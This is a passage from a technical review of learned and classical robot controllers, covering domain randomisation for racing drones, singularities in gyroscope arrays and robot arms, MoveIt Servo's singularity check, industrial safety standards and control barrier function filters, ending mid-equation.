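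All of them commanded the motors directly. Each flew three times for 12 seconds, with the battery nearly empty by the third flight. The table gives the number of gates passed.

| Training variation | 3-inch, real | 3-inch, simulated | 5-inch, real | 5-inch, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5–7 | 46 | 8–13 | 59–60 |
| 10% | 38–39 | 46 | 46–47 | 58 |
| 20% | 35–36 | 43 | 48–49 | 58 |
| 30% | 37 | 41 | 41–42 | 48 |
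| General network | 31 | 42 | 46 | 53 |

The networks trained without variation were at or near the top in simulation but failed on both real drones, soon missing the gates. A variation of 10% was enough to fix this. Three flights per network is a small sample, but the drop from about 39 gates to 5 or 7 is large enough to be clear without a statistical test. More variation reduced speed in most cases. On the smaller drone, the general network passed a fifth fewer gates than the best specialised one.

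Varying the drone's parameters in training protects a network only within the range covered. In 1,000 simulated runs per network, networks trained for one drone crashed the other in 99.8 to 100% of runs, even with 30% variation, because the two drones' parameter ranges do not overlap. The general network crashed the smaller drone in 5.4% of runs and the larger in 1.2%.

Bahnam and colleagues mostly trained their competition networks with variations of 40 or 50%. On the networks' fastest lap, the measured forces and motor speeds mostly stayed within 30% of the model but sometimes differed by more, and the drone kept flying. A drone is evidently much more likely to keep flying when a few quantities briefly leave a range than when its controller was trained for a different machine.

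A controller can also estimate the limit while it runs. In *One Model to Drift Them All*, Djeumou, Lew and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model to propose plausible parameters for the car from recent measurements, which an optimiser then used for planning. With one model, the controller drifted both the Supra and the Lexus on different tyres and in varying road conditions. This model matched those specialised for each task and outperformed them in unfamiliar conditions. The battery reading in the drone trials serves a similar purpose with a single number.

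### Gyroscopes that line up

A control moment gyroscope is a heavy wheel that spins at constant speed in a frame, called a gimbal, which a motor can tilt. Tilting the wheel changes the direction of its angular momentum, which exerts a torque on the spacecraft at right angles to both the spin axis and the gimbal axis. This torque is much larger than the gimbal motor's own torque, which makes these devices attractive for turning large spacecraft.

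If every wheel has angular momentum *h*, the torque on the spacecraft is h A δ̇, where δ̇ lists the gimbal speeds and each column of the Jacobian *A* is the torque direction of one gyroscope. Many designs mount four gyroscopes on the faces of a pyramid. *Angular Momentum Control Strategy of Control Moment Gyroscope Array* (2025) uses this layout with faces inclined at 54.7 degrees. With c = 0.577 and s = 0.816, the cosine and sine of that angle, the Jacobian is

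```
A = [ −c cos δ₁     sin δ₂    c cos δ₃    −sin δ₄  ]
    [   −sin δ₁  −c cos δ₂      sin δ₃   c cos δ₄  ]
    [  s cos δ₁   s cos δ₂    s cos δ₃   s cos δ₄  ]
```

When all four gimbals are at 90 degrees, the bottom row becomes zero, so no gimbal motion produces torque about the vertical axis. The wheels' total momentum then points upward and is at its maximum in that direction, 3.27*h*. This is an external singularity, the equivalent of a robot arm at full stretch.

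With the gimbals at −90, 0, 90 and 0 degrees, the top row is zero, so the array cannot produce torque about the first horizontal axis. Its total momentum along that axis is only 1.15*h*, though it can store up to 3.15*h* there. A controller can therefore run into this internal singularity, like a wrist singularity, well inside the machine's range.

Near the singular position, the required gimbal speeds grow as an arm's joint speeds do. Suppose *h* is 1 N·m·s and the spacecraft needs 0.1 N·m about the lost axis. If gimbals 2 and 4 are 10 degrees from the singular position, they have to turn at 0.29 rad/s in opposite directions. At 1 degree, they have to turn at 2.9 rad/s. No calculation can avoid these speeds, because the other two gyroscopes produce no torque about that axis.

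### Classical steering laws

A steering law for control moment gyroscopes (CMGs) converts the desired torque into gimbal speeds. Jung and Tsiotras, in *An Experimental Comparison of CMG Steering Control Laws*, describe four such laws, whose mathematics is nearly the same as that for robot arms.

The pseudoinverse fails at a singularity, as it does for an arm, and also tends to drive the gimbals towards one. The "singularity robust" law is damped least squares under another name. In place of λ² it uses

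α = α₀ exp(−det(A Aᵀ))

so that the damping is greatest at a singularity. The "singular direction avoidance" law damps only the smallest singular value, which leaves a smaller torque error.

Damping can leave the array stuck. In the internal singularity above, a command for torque purely about the lost axis produces no gimbal motion, just as a damped, perfectly straight arm does not move when its target is directly inward. The fourth law, which the engineer Bong Wie proposed, adds oscillating off-diagonal terms to the weights. A command about one axis then affects the others too, which moves the gimbals out of the singular position but produces some unwanted torque.

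Four gyroscopes have one spare degree of freedom, so they can move without producing net torque, as a seven-joint arm can move its elbow while its hand stays still. Such motion steers the array away from some singularities but not all. Planning the whole manoeuvre in advance can avoid more of them, though the calculation is usually too slow to run on board. *Attitude Trajectory Optimization and Momentum Conservation with Control Moment Gyroscopes* (2022) points out that a common shortcut, which plans body torques first and then converts them to gimbal speeds, breaks down where the Jacobian is singular.

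Wheels that can change speed can also supply torque in the lost direction, because speeding up or slowing down a wheel produces torque along its spin axis. In the internal singularity above, two of the spin axes lie along the lost direction, so speeding up one wheel and slowing the other produces the torque that tilting cannot, though without the gyroscopic amplification. *Validation of Steering Law for a 4-Variable-Speed Single-Gimbal Control Moment Gyroscope*, presented in August 2026, tests a weighted pseudoinverse for such wheels on a platform that floats on an air bearing.

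### Learned gyroscope steering

There is much less evidence for learned steering of control moment gyroscopes than for learned drifting or racing. Papakonstantinou, Daramouskas and colleagues (2022) addressed singularities directly in *A Machine Learning Approach for Global Steering Control Moment Gyroscope Clusters*. They used a heuristic search to generate examples for a four-gyroscope pyramid, then trained neural networks and random forests (collections of decision trees) on them to predict useful torque-free motions. The trained models quickly provide a substitute for planning that a spacecraft cannot do on board.

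*Angular Momentum Control Strategy of Control Moment Gyroscope Array* gives the network a larger role. Its policy, trained with the reinforcement-learning algorithm TD3, receives the spacecraft's attitude, its turning rate and the array's total momentum, and outputs momentum commands for the array. The policy was tested only in simulation, where it turned the spacecraft by more than 60 degrees in under a minute and held the attitude to about 10⁻³ in the paper's units, or roughly 0.2 degrees. Simulated disturbances made little difference.

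These headline figures measure pointing, which can be good even if the array never comes near a singularity. The choice of inputs is also a problem, because total momentum does not show how close the array is to a singularity. Gimbal angles of −90, 0, 90 and 0 degrees give a total of 1.15*h* along the first axis, and the array is singular. Angles of 47, 180, −47 and 0 degrees give the same total, but the smallest singular value is 0.56, so the array is well away from a singularity. The policy receives identical momentum readings in both cases, so the steering law has to keep the gimbals in the nonsingular arrangement.

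Adding the gimbal angles to the network's inputs would remove the ambiguity. An informative test would then be to start the array in the internal singularity, command torque about the lost axis, and compare the torque error and gimbal speed under the learned law with those under Wie's. Jung and Tsiotras had suitable equipment, a platform of about 100 kg that sat on an air bearing and carried four gyroscopes in a pyramid.

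*LeLaR* (2025) describes the first in-orbit demonstration of an AI-based attitude controller, on the small satellite InnoCube, though with different actuators. In an experiment on December 15, 2025, the controller ran six manoeuvres in a row, with 150 seconds between them, and the researchers ran the same manoeuvres with the satellite's conventional controller. They measured how accurately the satellite held each attitude and recorded the wheels' torques and speeds.

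InnoCube turns with reaction wheels, which have fixed axes and exert torque by changing speed. Their Jacobian is constant, so three wheels whose axes do not lie in one plane never become singular, and they lose authority only when a wheel reaches its maximum torque or speed. The flight is good evidence that a learned controller can work on a real spacecraft, but it did not test what happens when gyroscopes line up. Even for ordinary saturation, *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026) cautions that a safety claim depends on how a controller handles its limits. Training may only penalise violations or keep them rare on average, whereas a filter in flight can block them.

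## Detecting a singular configuration before control is lost

To slow down, stop or change course in time, a controller needs a measure of how much control authority is left. Total momentum alone does not provide this measure for a gyroscope array. A robot arm is easier to monitor because its joint angles determine the Jacobian, from which the controller can compute three possible warning signals: the smallest singular value, the condition number and manipulability. A fourth signal, the difference between commanded and measured motion, does not require the Jacobian.

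### Four warning signals

The smallest singular value of the Jacobian, σ, is the easiest measure to relate to the hardware's limits. The hand's speed in its weakest direction cannot exceed σΩ, where Ω is the cap on overall joint speed. If the hand must be able to move at speed *s* in every direction, an alarm should sound when σ falls below *s*/Ω. For a hand speed of 0.1 m/s and a joint speed cap of 3 rad/s, the threshold is 0.033.

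The other two Jacobian signals do not give the joint speed directly, as four cases of the two-link arm show.

| Links and elbow angle | Smallest singular value | Condition number | Manipulability | Joint speed for 0.1 m/s in the weakest direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m, 90° | 0.62 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.16 rad/s |
| 1 m, 10° (nearly straight) | 0.078 | 29 | 0.17 | 1.3 rad/s |
| 1 m, 176.6° (nearly folded) | 0.059 | 17 | 0.059 | 1.7 rad/s |
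| 10 cm, 90° | 0.062 | 2.6 | 0.01 | 1.6 rad/s |

The last three cases have similar smallest singular values and need similar joint speeds, but their condition numbers range from 2.6 to 29 and their manipulability from 0.01 to 0.17. An alarm that sounds when manipulability is below 0.02 would sound constantly on the small arm, whose manipulability never exceeds 0.01. Dividing manipulability by the arm's own maximum fixes this. But manipulability is the product of the singular values, so even after this correction a large value can offset a small one. For example, singular values of 2.2 and 0.078 give a manipulability of 0.17, as do two values of 0.41.

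The condition number has a different weakness when the Jacobian covers both translation and rotation. Take a single 0.5 m link with a motor at its base and a second motor at its tip that turns the hand. The task is to control the hand's sideways speed and its turning rate, so the Jacobian is

```
J = [ 0.5   0 ]
    [ 1     1 ]
```

A device that is never singular can have a condition number of 4.3 when length is measured in metres and 50 when it is measured in centimetres. Always using metres does not solve the problem, because the same device with a 5 cm link has a condition number of 40. The condition number is independent of an arm's size only when every row of the Jacobian has the same units. Changing units is less of a problem for manipulability, because it multiplies the value by the same factor in every posture.

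Treating translation and rotation separately, as Haviland and Corke advise, avoids the problem. Some software does this. For example, *utils.cpp* in Tesseract, an open-source ROS package for motion planning, calculates separate measures for linear and angular motion.

If engineers know which joint angles make an arm singular, they can monitor those angles directly. ABB's *Limit avoidance distance* (2018) describes such a setting for the IRB 14000, a robot with two seven-joint arms. When the software adjusts the elbow's position, it keeps the arm a set distance, 1 degree by default, from the nearest singularity or joint limit. The only singularities it handles are those where axis 2 or axis 5 is at zero, and a negative value switches the setting off.

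Comparing commanded and measured motion can reveal losses that the Jacobian does not show, such as a saturated motor or a jammed joint. It also helps distinguish causes. If the joints follow their commands but the hand moves less than commanded, the software that converts hand commands into joint commands is probably limiting the motion, as damping does near a singular configuration. If a joint moves less than commanded, the cause is more likely in the motor, the joint or something the arm has touched.

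The gap between the hand's commanded and actual speed appears only after the loss of control has begun. With an exact inverse, the two-link arm with 1 m links shows no gap until its elbow saturates. At 0.1 m/s, this happens 11 ms before full stretch, far too late for a policy that acts ten times a second. With damping of 0.1, the gap appears much earlier, and the hand is already well below its commanded speed at an elbow angle of 10 degrees.

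### How MoveIt Servo slows and stops an arm

MoveIt Servo is a widely used open-source program that turns a stream of commands into joint motions. MoveIt's *Realtime Servo* describes the program's singularity check as a safety feature and notes that the commands can come from a person or other autonomous software. The check uses the condition number of the full Jacobian, which mixes metres and radians.

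The current code is in Zelenak and Ibrahim (2023), in *common.cpp*. In every cycle, the program

1. calculates the singular values of the Jacobian, and from them the condition number κ;
2. finds the hand direction with the smallest singular value, takes a small trial step along it in its model of the arm and recalculates κ, to learn which way along that direction leads towards the singularity;
3. counts the command as approaching if any part of it, however small, points that way, and as leaving otherwise;
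4. multiplies the movement of every joint by one scale factor.

The third step needs the trial because the mathematics gives the weakest direction only up to its sign. Between a lower threshold of 17 and a hard stop at 30, the scale factor is

1 − (κ − 17)/(U − 17)

where U is 30 for a command that approaches the singularity. For one that leaves, U is 17 + 2 × (30 − 17) = 43, so the arm slows less on the way out. The values 17, 30 and the multiplier of 2 are the defaults that MoveIt lists for its Humble release, and users can change all three.

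An older version of the check, in *utilities.cpp* (Zelenak, 2022), uses the same formula but handles values above 30 differently. The table applies the Humble defaults to both versions and gives the matching elbow angles for the two-link arm with 1 m links.

| Condition number | Elbow angle | Speed when approaching | Speed when leaving, 2022 code | Speed when leaving, current code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
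| 17 | 16.7° | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 23.5 | 12.2° | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| just under 30 | 9.5° | almost 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 35 | 8.2° | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 43 or more | 6.7° or less | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 100% in the fourth row looks like an oversight. The 2022 code applies the formula only below 30 and halts an arm moving away from the singularity only at 43 or above, so between those values the arm moves away at full speed. The current code removes that jump in speed by halting motion in either direction at 30 or above.

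Once the condition number reaches 30, no hand command can bring the arm back, even one that points straight away from the singularity. An operator has to switch to joint commands or move the arm by other means.

An arm can pass the stop threshold of 30 if it starts beyond it or if a joint command moves it there. A fast hand command can also carry it past, because the program checks the arm only once per cycle, by default every 34 milliseconds. If the motors respond at once and nothing smooths the command, a two-link arm moving outward at 0.4 m/s goes from the start of the slowdown to beyond the stop threshold in two or three cycles. At 0.1 m/s, it slowly approaches the threshold without crossing it.

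In a ROS help forum post titled *Very close to a singularity, emergency stop*, akumar3.1428 (2022) asked about a simulated UR5 that produced the message in the title in response to a very small command. The alarm may have been correct, since a UR5 with all its joints at zero has a straight elbow, which is a singular configuration.

### Alarms that come too early

On the two-link arm, the stop at 9.5 degrees shortens the 2 m reach by 6.9 mm and removes 0.7% of the area the hand can cover. The slowdown starts 2.1 cm from the edge. Losing so little space would affect few tasks, though it would affect one done at the edge.

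Whether the stop is too early depends on the hand's speed. At 0.1 m/s, the elbow needs only 1.2 rad/s when the program stops it, and it would not reach a 3 rad/s limit until 3.8 degrees. At 0.4 m/s, the default top speed in the Humble release, the elbow would reach that limit at 15.3 degrees without the check. The slowdown begins shortly before that, at 16.7 degrees, and keeps the elbow below 2.8 rad/s until the stop. An alarm that compares σ with *s*/Ω would adjust to the speed automatically, whereas a fixed condition-number threshold suits only one speed and one arm.

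Like damping that depends only on posture, the check also slows the sideways motion of a nearly straight arm, which is in no difficulty. The scale factor applies to the whole command, so past 30 the hand cannot move sideways at all. Just below 30 the behaviour is odder still. The weakest direction is tilted by about 1 degree from the line between the shoulder and the hand, so a purely sideways command has a tiny component along it. In one sideways direction the program counts this as approaching and slows the arm almost to a halt. In the other it counts as leaving, and the arm moves at half speed. (A dead band that ignores such small components would remove the difference.)

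For a wrist whose three axes meet at a point, the condition number of the rotational part is cot(θ/2), where θ is the angle of joint 5 from the singular position. If the check used only that part, the arm would begin to slow at 6.7 degrees and stop at 3.8 degrees. The blocked zone would cover only about 1/900 of the directions in which the tool can point relative to the forearm. However, an arm following a straight path through the middle of the zone would stop even in open space, whereas a damped controller would continue with some error.

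When the robot has no solver of its own, the program uses a plain, undamped pseudoinverse (O'Neil, Zelenak and colleagues, 2023, *command.cpp*). As a second safeguard, it slows all the joints in the same proportion before sending the command if any of them exceeds its speed limit (O'Neil, Zelenak and colleagues, 2023, *servo.cpp*).

Speed limits alone would still leave too little margin very close to a singular configuration. At 3 rad/s the elbow turns 5.8 degrees in one cycle, so an arm within 5.8 degrees of straight could pass through the straight posture before the program recalculates. Triggering the stop at 9.5 degrees from straight leaves more than one full cycle before the arm could reach that posture. Triggering it at 3 degrees would need a faster loop or a lower speed.

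### What safety standards require

Standards for industrial robots have mostly treated singular configurations as a danger to the person who programs the arm. *New Thinking in Machinery Safeguarding Strategy* (Fryman, 2002) explains the rule in the 1999 American standard. During teaching, a programmer stands inside the fenced area while the motors are live, and the hand-held control unit is the main protection. Near a singularity, the arm may move in ways the programmer did not command, and it can exceed the safe slow speed even while the tool stands still. For example, if joint 1 turns at 3 rad/s and the elbow is 0.5 m from the joint's axis, the elbow moves at 1.5 m/s.

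The 1999 standard required manufacturers to make the robot stop before correcting for a singularity, notify the operator of it, and wait for a specific response before continuing. The pause gave the programmer time to teach a different point or step out of the way. The rule applied only in teach mode. The 2012 edition includes an exception for arms that can pass through a singularity without hazardous movement.

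A contents list from DIN, the German standards body, shows a clause called "Singularity protection" in an earlier edition of the international standard. In ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the two clauses on singularity are 5.2.3, which covers the controls, and 7.5.8, which covers the handbook. ISO sells the full text and its free preview gives only the clause titles, so there is no public record of whether the stop-and-warn requirement is unchanged. Both clauses are short, judging by the page numbers, and 5.2.3 shares a single page with at least part of four others.

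The European version, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), includes a table that links its clauses to the requirements of the EU's Machinery Directive. The row on uncontrolled movements lists four clauses, including those on position holding and hazardous energy, but neither of the two clauses on singularity. Clause 5.2.3 appears only under the general principles of safety integration, which cover the whole chapter on design. This suggests that the drafters did not regard singularity mainly as a problem of uncontrolled movement, though the table gives little indication of how strict clause 5.2.3 is.

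Whether a duty like the one of 1999 covers a learned controller depends partly on the mode of operation. KAN, a German occupational-safety commission, describes the draft in *Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots*, which distinguishes manual mode, used for programming, from automatic mode, used for running the program. A policy working on a production line would presumably run in automatic mode, where such a duty would not apply. Recording demonstrations by hand would be closer to teaching.

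The 2025 standard is also limited to workplaces that exclude the public and where the operators are working adults. It does not cover consumer products, service robots that the public can approach, medical robots or space robots. A household robot therefore falls outside it, even if it has the same arm, policy and singular configurations as a factory robot. For an arm on a mobile platform, the standard does not cover hazards from the platform's movement.

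In its manual, Universal Robots requires users to make sure that the "very sudden and fast movements" near a singularity do not endanger anyone within range of the arm, its tool or the workpiece. The company also suggests ways to avoid each kind of singularity. Users can keep equipment within the recommended reach, turn the mounting of the base so that the cylinder above and below it, where movement is difficult, lies away from the work, and mount the tool at an angle so that it can point horizontally without lining up the wrist joints.

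The manual's advice to limit the elbow's speed and acceleration helps when the arm is fully extended, where the elbow is the joint that turns quickly. It does little at a wrist singularity, where the wrist joints turn quickly but the elbow may hardly move. Limiting the speed and acceleration of every joint would be safer.

### Monitors under a learned policy

MoveIt Servo accepts hand velocities, hand poses and joint velocities. Its singularity check covers hand velocities and poses, but not joint velocities. sea-bass and sjahr, in *[Servo] Use velocity scaling properly in Cartesian and pose tracking commands*, added the check for pose commands in a later change to the rewritten program. Before that change, a policy that sent target poses through the code had no singularity check.

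MoveIt Servo doesn't check for singularities when it receives joint commands, though it still enforces speed limits, slows the arm near a collision and halts it near its joint end stops. A policy that sends joint targets or torques straight to the robot's own controller bypasses MoveIt Servo entirely. Such policies may become common, because joint actions scored higher than hand actions in every pairing that Feng and colleagues tested on single arms.

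Joint commands avoid the runaway calculation, so the gap in coverage matters less than it may seem, but they do not prevent the loss of control authority. A handover can still go wrong if a joint policy leaves the elbow at 5 degrees and a person takes over with a joystick that commands hand velocity. The condition number is then about 57, so the arm will not respond in any direction until the person switches to joint control.

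Policies that output hand motions have the opposite problem. When the check halts the arm, the policy's next camera image is almost identical to the last, so it may well repeat the same command. Even if it has learned to back away, the current code blocks the retreat. Other software can read the program's status from MoveIt, so it could detect the halt and use joint commands to move the arm back through its last few recorded postures. The policy could also take the status as an input, but it would then need training examples in which the arm had halted.

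Whatever the policy outputs, a separate program can read the joint angles, calculate the smallest singular value and sound an alarm when it falls too low. Prediction is easier when the policy outputs joint targets, because each target is a posture whose singular values the program can calculate before the arm moves. If a policy plans 24 joint targets at eight per second, the program can check the next three seconds of motion. With hand targets, it first has to work out which posture the inverse kinematics will produce. Safety filters go further than an alarm and alter the command, in some cases with a mathematical guarantee.

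Another approach is to detect signs that the policy itself is failing. The detector might use camera images, the policy's internal activity or the disagreement between several sampled actions. None of these measures control authority directly. An elbow at 4 degrees looks almost the same to a camera as one at 2 degrees, though the second requires twice the joint speed. Disagreement between samples mainly shows that a situation is unfamiliar. If the training data included few stretched arms, the samples might disagree near full stretch and give a useful warning. But the policy that Guptasarma and colleagues trained to fetch a cup at the edge of the workspace would probably show little disagreement there, because all of its demonstrations went to that edge.

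Detectors that compare commands with actual motion have a better chance of detecting a singular configuration. J-PARC, from Jo and colleagues, can infer a locked joint in this way. At a singular configuration, however, every joint may follow its command perfectly while the hand falls short of its commanded motion, so a detector that monitors only joint tracking would miss the problem. SPINDLE, from Mohsen and colleagues, tracks the hand and would register the shortfall, but that measurement alone cannot show whether friction or geometry caused it. Adding the smallest singular value as an input would let either system distinguish the two causes.

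The detection rate for failed tasks is a poor measure of how well a detector catches lost control authority, because a robot can drop a cup without losing control and can complete a task after losing control for a second. A test therefore has to define loss of control authority separately from task failure. For example, it could count an event whenever the hand achieves less than half of its commanded speed in its weakest direction while nothing touches the arm. The test should then count the alarms that come early enough for the controller to act, and the false alarms per hour of ordinary work. If a detector catches all of 59 such events, its true detection rate is at least 95%, with 95% confidence. Robots already record the necessary joint angles and commands, so researchers could run this test on existing logs if they can tell from them when the arm was touching something.

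## Proofs and safety filters for learned controllers

Even an alarm that catches 95% of losses of control authority misses some, so ruling them out takes a proof. Engineers can prove that the network's outputs never take the machine into a forbidden state. Or they can add a safety filter, which changes each of the network's commands only as much as needed to keep the machine within stated limits, and prove that the filter works. A proof about the filter applies whatever the network outputs, so it still holds after the network is retrained, and the filter is small enough to analyse by hand. Recent work on singular configurations mostly relies on filters.

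### A barrier for the two-link arm

These filters use a control barrier function, a function *h* of the machine's state that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. As with the floor under manipulability in hand-written control, the filter enforces

dh/dt ≥ −αh

on every command, so the safety margin *h* can never cross zero. With α at 5 per second, it can lose at most about 5% of its value in 10 milliseconds.

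For the two-link arm with 1 m links, let the smallest singular value σ have a floor of 0.1, so that h = σ − 0.1. Turning the shoulder rotates the whole arm without changing σ, which therefore depends only on the elbow angle *q*:

σ² = 3/2 + cos q − ½√(8 cos²q + 12 cos q + 5)

By the chain rule, σ changes at a rate of σ′(q) times the elbow speed, where σ′ is the slope of σ against *q*. The barrier condition becomes

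σ′(q) × elbow speed ≥ −α(σ − 0.1)

Once the controller has read the elbow angle, σ and σ′ are known numbers, so the condition is a linear limit on joint speed. The table shows how this limit affects a command to move the hand outward at 0.1 m/s when α is 5 per second.

| Elbow angle | σ | Fastest straightening allowed | Elbow speed the command needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.231 | 1.53 rad/s | 0.39 rad/s | passes |
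| 20° | 0.155 | 0.63 rad/s | 0.58 rad/s | passes |
| 15° | 0.117 | 0.19 rad/s | 0.77 rad/s | hand slows to 0.025 m/s |
| 12.8° | 0.100 | 0 | 0.9 rad/s | hand stops |

The arm loses the last 1.3 cm of its reach. The condition allows the shoulder to turn at any speed, so a nearly straight arm can still swing sideways. MoveIt Servo's threshold check does not allow this. The condition also allows the elbow to bend until 120 degrees, where σ peaks. Beyond that, it limits bending instead of straightening and keeps the elbow 5.7 degrees short of fully folded.

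The barrier condition does not determine how the filter changes the rest of a command. At 15 degrees, the outward command requires 0.77 rad/s at the elbow and 0.38 rad/s in the opposite direction at the shoulder. A filter that makes the smallest change to the joint speeds cuts the elbow to 0.19 rad/s and leaves the shoulder speed unchanged, so the hand moves sideways at 0.57 m/s, almost six times the commanded speed. A filter that makes the smallest change to the hand's velocity slows both joints by the same factor, so the hand stays on its commanded line. Both filters satisfy the condition and keep σ above 0.1.

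### The general theorem and its simulations

In *Task-Space Singularity Avoidance for Control Affine Systems Using Control Barrier Functions*, Forghani, Raval and colleagues (2026) extend this argument to a broad class of machines. They put the floor under the eigenvalues of J Jᵀ, the squares of the singular values, and their filter minimises the change in hand velocity. Under their theorem, a machine that starts above the floor stays above it if, at every safe state, either the inputs can change the eigenvalue or the machine's own drift does not lower it too fast. On the two-link arm, the inputs cannot change σ at an elbow angle of 120 degrees, but the theorem still applies because the arm does not drift and the margin is largest there.

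The proof also requires each eigenvalue to be differentiable, which can fail where two eigenvalues are equal. The eigenvalues are never equal for an arm with two equal links, but they can be for an arm with a 6-by-6 Jacobian.

In the arm simulation, the first target was exactly at the arm's full reach and the second was well inside the workspace. Joint speeds spiked without the barrier. Adding it reduced the spikes by a factor of about 70 at the shoulder and 100 at the elbow.

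Those figures depend on the test as much as on the filter. The unfiltered controller uses an undamped pseudoinverse and commands a hand speed proportional to the remaining distance, so the elbow slows down as the arm straightens. The spike most likely comes when the hand moves back inward toward the second target, and its size is then proportional to 1/sin(q/2), where q is the remaining elbow angle. If the arm had spent longer at the first target, q would have been smaller and the same filter would have produced a larger improvement. Damped least squares would also have removed the spike, but Forghani and colleagues do not test it.

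Unlike damping, the barrier ensures that the arm can easily move back from the edge. With a floor of 0.1 and joints that can turn at 3 rad/s, the two-link arm can always retreat at about 0.3 m/s. If a damped arm becomes perfectly straight, an inward command produces no joint motion.

The second simulation steers a magnetic suturing needle with four electromagnets around a workspace 35 mm across. The four currents determine two position coordinates and one orientation angle. Because the formula for the eigenvalues is too long to use, Forghani and colleagues computed the singular values numerically across the workspace. They represented the bad configurations as points, enclosed them in a surface and treated the enclosed region as an obstacle. The needle followed its stitch with a root-mean-square position error of 0.99 mm, and no current exceeded 4 A.

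It did so by tilting, with a typical orientation error of 0.65 rad (37 degrees), which the paper calls small enough not to harm a stitch in flexible tissue. Surgeons might want that claim tested. The theorem also applies less directly to this version, because a surface drawn around sampled points can miss a bad configuration between them.

### 168 constraints at once

A real robot has to avoid many things besides singular configurations. In March 2025, developers at Stanford presented operational-space control barrier functions, a safety filter that handles many such constraints in one optimisation. The filter weighs changes to the hand's motion separately from changes to the arm's spare motion, so it can bend the elbow out of the way without disturbing the hand.

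On a model of the seven-joint Franka Panda, the filter enforced 168 constraints together. Of these, 126 kept the whole arm inside a box, 21 prevented collisions, 14 covered joint limits, 6 kept the hand inside a box, and one, the singularity constraint, kept manipulability above a minimum. On a small desktop computer, the filter ran at an average of 3,240 Hz when it commanded joint speeds and 2,940 Hz when it commanded torques. With the singularity constraint alone, the rates were 9,550 and 6,140 Hz. Computing time is therefore no obstacle to adding this constraint to an existing filter.

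The developers also ran the filter on a real Panda, with torque commands at 1,000 Hz. In one of four experiments, a person used remote control to move the arm quickly in and out of near-singular postures, at a manipulability of about 0.01. The other three tested collisions and workspace limits, and the arm came within 6 mm of those limits without crossing them. The singularity experiment is the best hardware evidence for a singularity barrier so far, but one demonstration on one arm gives little indication of how often the filter would fail.

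### Soundness and completeness

A way around the problem of equal eigenvalues is to constrain the whole matrix. Gessow, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Decay Matrix Control Barrier Functions*, require that

H = J Jᵀ − σ₀²I

never has a negative eigenvalue, which is the same as keeping every singular value at or above σ₀. The usual rule for such matrices requires dH/dt + αH to have no negative eigenvalue either, and this rule blocks harmless commands. When only the shoulder turns, the ellipse of hand velocities keeps its shape but rotates, so the entries of *H* change although the safety margin does not. In the paper's example, with links of 1 m and 0.75 m, a floor of 0.6 and α at 1 per second, the usual rule never lets the shoulder turn alone faster than 0.82 rad/s. At the floor it forbids such a turn completely.

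Gessow and colleagues call a rule *sound* if, at the edge of the safe region, it accepts only commands that do not reduce the margin. They call it *complete* if it accepts every such command. A filter needs both properties, because a sound rule could uselessly reject every command and a complete rule could accept dangerous ones. An earlier improvement multiplies α by a weight that the filter sets each cycle. That rule is sound but not complete, since no weight makes it accept the shoulder turn at the floor. Gessow and colleagues replace the single weight with a matrix of weights and prove that the resulting rule is both sound and complete.

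They also prove that the filtered command varies continuously and keeps the machine safe, provided at every point on the edge of the safe region some command can increase the margin. In six simulated cases, the target would have led the arm out of the safe region, but all three rules kept it safe. The matrix version stayed closest to the target and took 0.137 milliseconds per cycle, compared with 0.082 for the usual rule.

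The test sets the floor σ₀ strangely high, at 0.6. With the shorter second link, the hand must then stay between 0.92 m and 1.51 m from the shoulder, a region with 48% of the area it could otherwise cover. (Gessow and colleagues measure both link angles from the horizontal, so their singular values differ from those in the table above.) More seriously, the test omits a comparison with the plain barrier on the smallest eigenvalue. They prove that, wherever that eigenvalue is distinct from the others, the plain barrier accepts exactly the same commands as the matrix version at the edge of the allowed region. It is always distinct on a two-link arm, so the simpler filter might have tracked the target just as well. The matrix version should matter more on six- and seven-joint arms, which the paper does not test.

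### Where the premises fail

All these proofs assume that the controller has the exact Jacobian. For a rigid arm this is nearly true. Near full stretch, σ changes by about 0.0077 per degree of elbow angle, so raising the floor from 0.1 to 0.108 allows for a one-degree error in the elbow sensor. Accuracy is much harder to achieve for collision filters, because they depend on the obstacle's position.

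They also assume that the robot does what the filter tells it, which is less safe when a learned controller sits between the filter and the motors. Morton, Mohnot and Pavone (2026), in *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots*, tested this setup with learned policies that make a Unitree G1 humanoid follow a reference motion. In one simulation, a filter changed the reference to keep the robot's arms apart, but they collided because the policy tracked it imperfectly. In another, the reference for a karate chop stopped safely above a table, but the policy overshot and the hand passed the safe limit. A second filter on the policy's output fixed this. Morton and colleagues name singularity avoidance as a possible constraint, but their experiments cover collisions, joint limits and balance.

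An optimisation may also have no solution. Suppose the two-link arm's elbow is at 15 degrees and a wide flat object approaches the hand from the shoulder's side at 0.1 m/s. The object is too wide to avoid by moving sideways, so the hand has to move outward at the same speed. This requires the elbow to turn at 0.77 rad/s, but the singularity barrier allows only 0.19 rad/s. No command satisfies both conditions, although each is easy to satisfy alone. Joint limits can conflict with the barrier in the same way.

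When no command satisfies every safety constraint, Morton and colleagues soften the constraints so that the filter violates them a little instead of failing, which weakens the guarantee. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, sends the policy's original command to the robot unfiltered and records the event. This leaves the robot without a filter in the hardest situations. Holding the last safe posture would be a better default for an arm that is already moving slowly, though not if something is about to hit it.

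Limited motors cause a subtler failure. Forghani and colleagues note that their theorem does not guarantee a solution when inputs are bounded, and the theorems of Gessow and colleagues assume unlimited inputs. Suppose a barrier with α at 10 per second limits the joint speed of an elbow straightening at 3 rad/s. The barrier first intervenes at about 30 degrees. If the motor can slow the elbow by at most 10 rad/s², stopping takes 26 degrees, and the elbow ends up at about 4 degrees instead of 12.8 degrees. With α at 5 per second, the filter intervenes early enough for full braking to stop the elbow in time. The right α therefore depends on how quickly the motor can slow the joint, and a value that works on an arm may fail when that arm carries a heavy load.

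Woolfrey (2026), in *Simultaneous Force and Motion Control in Generalised Coordinates*, builds braking into the barrier itself:

h = a(m − m₀) − kinetic energy

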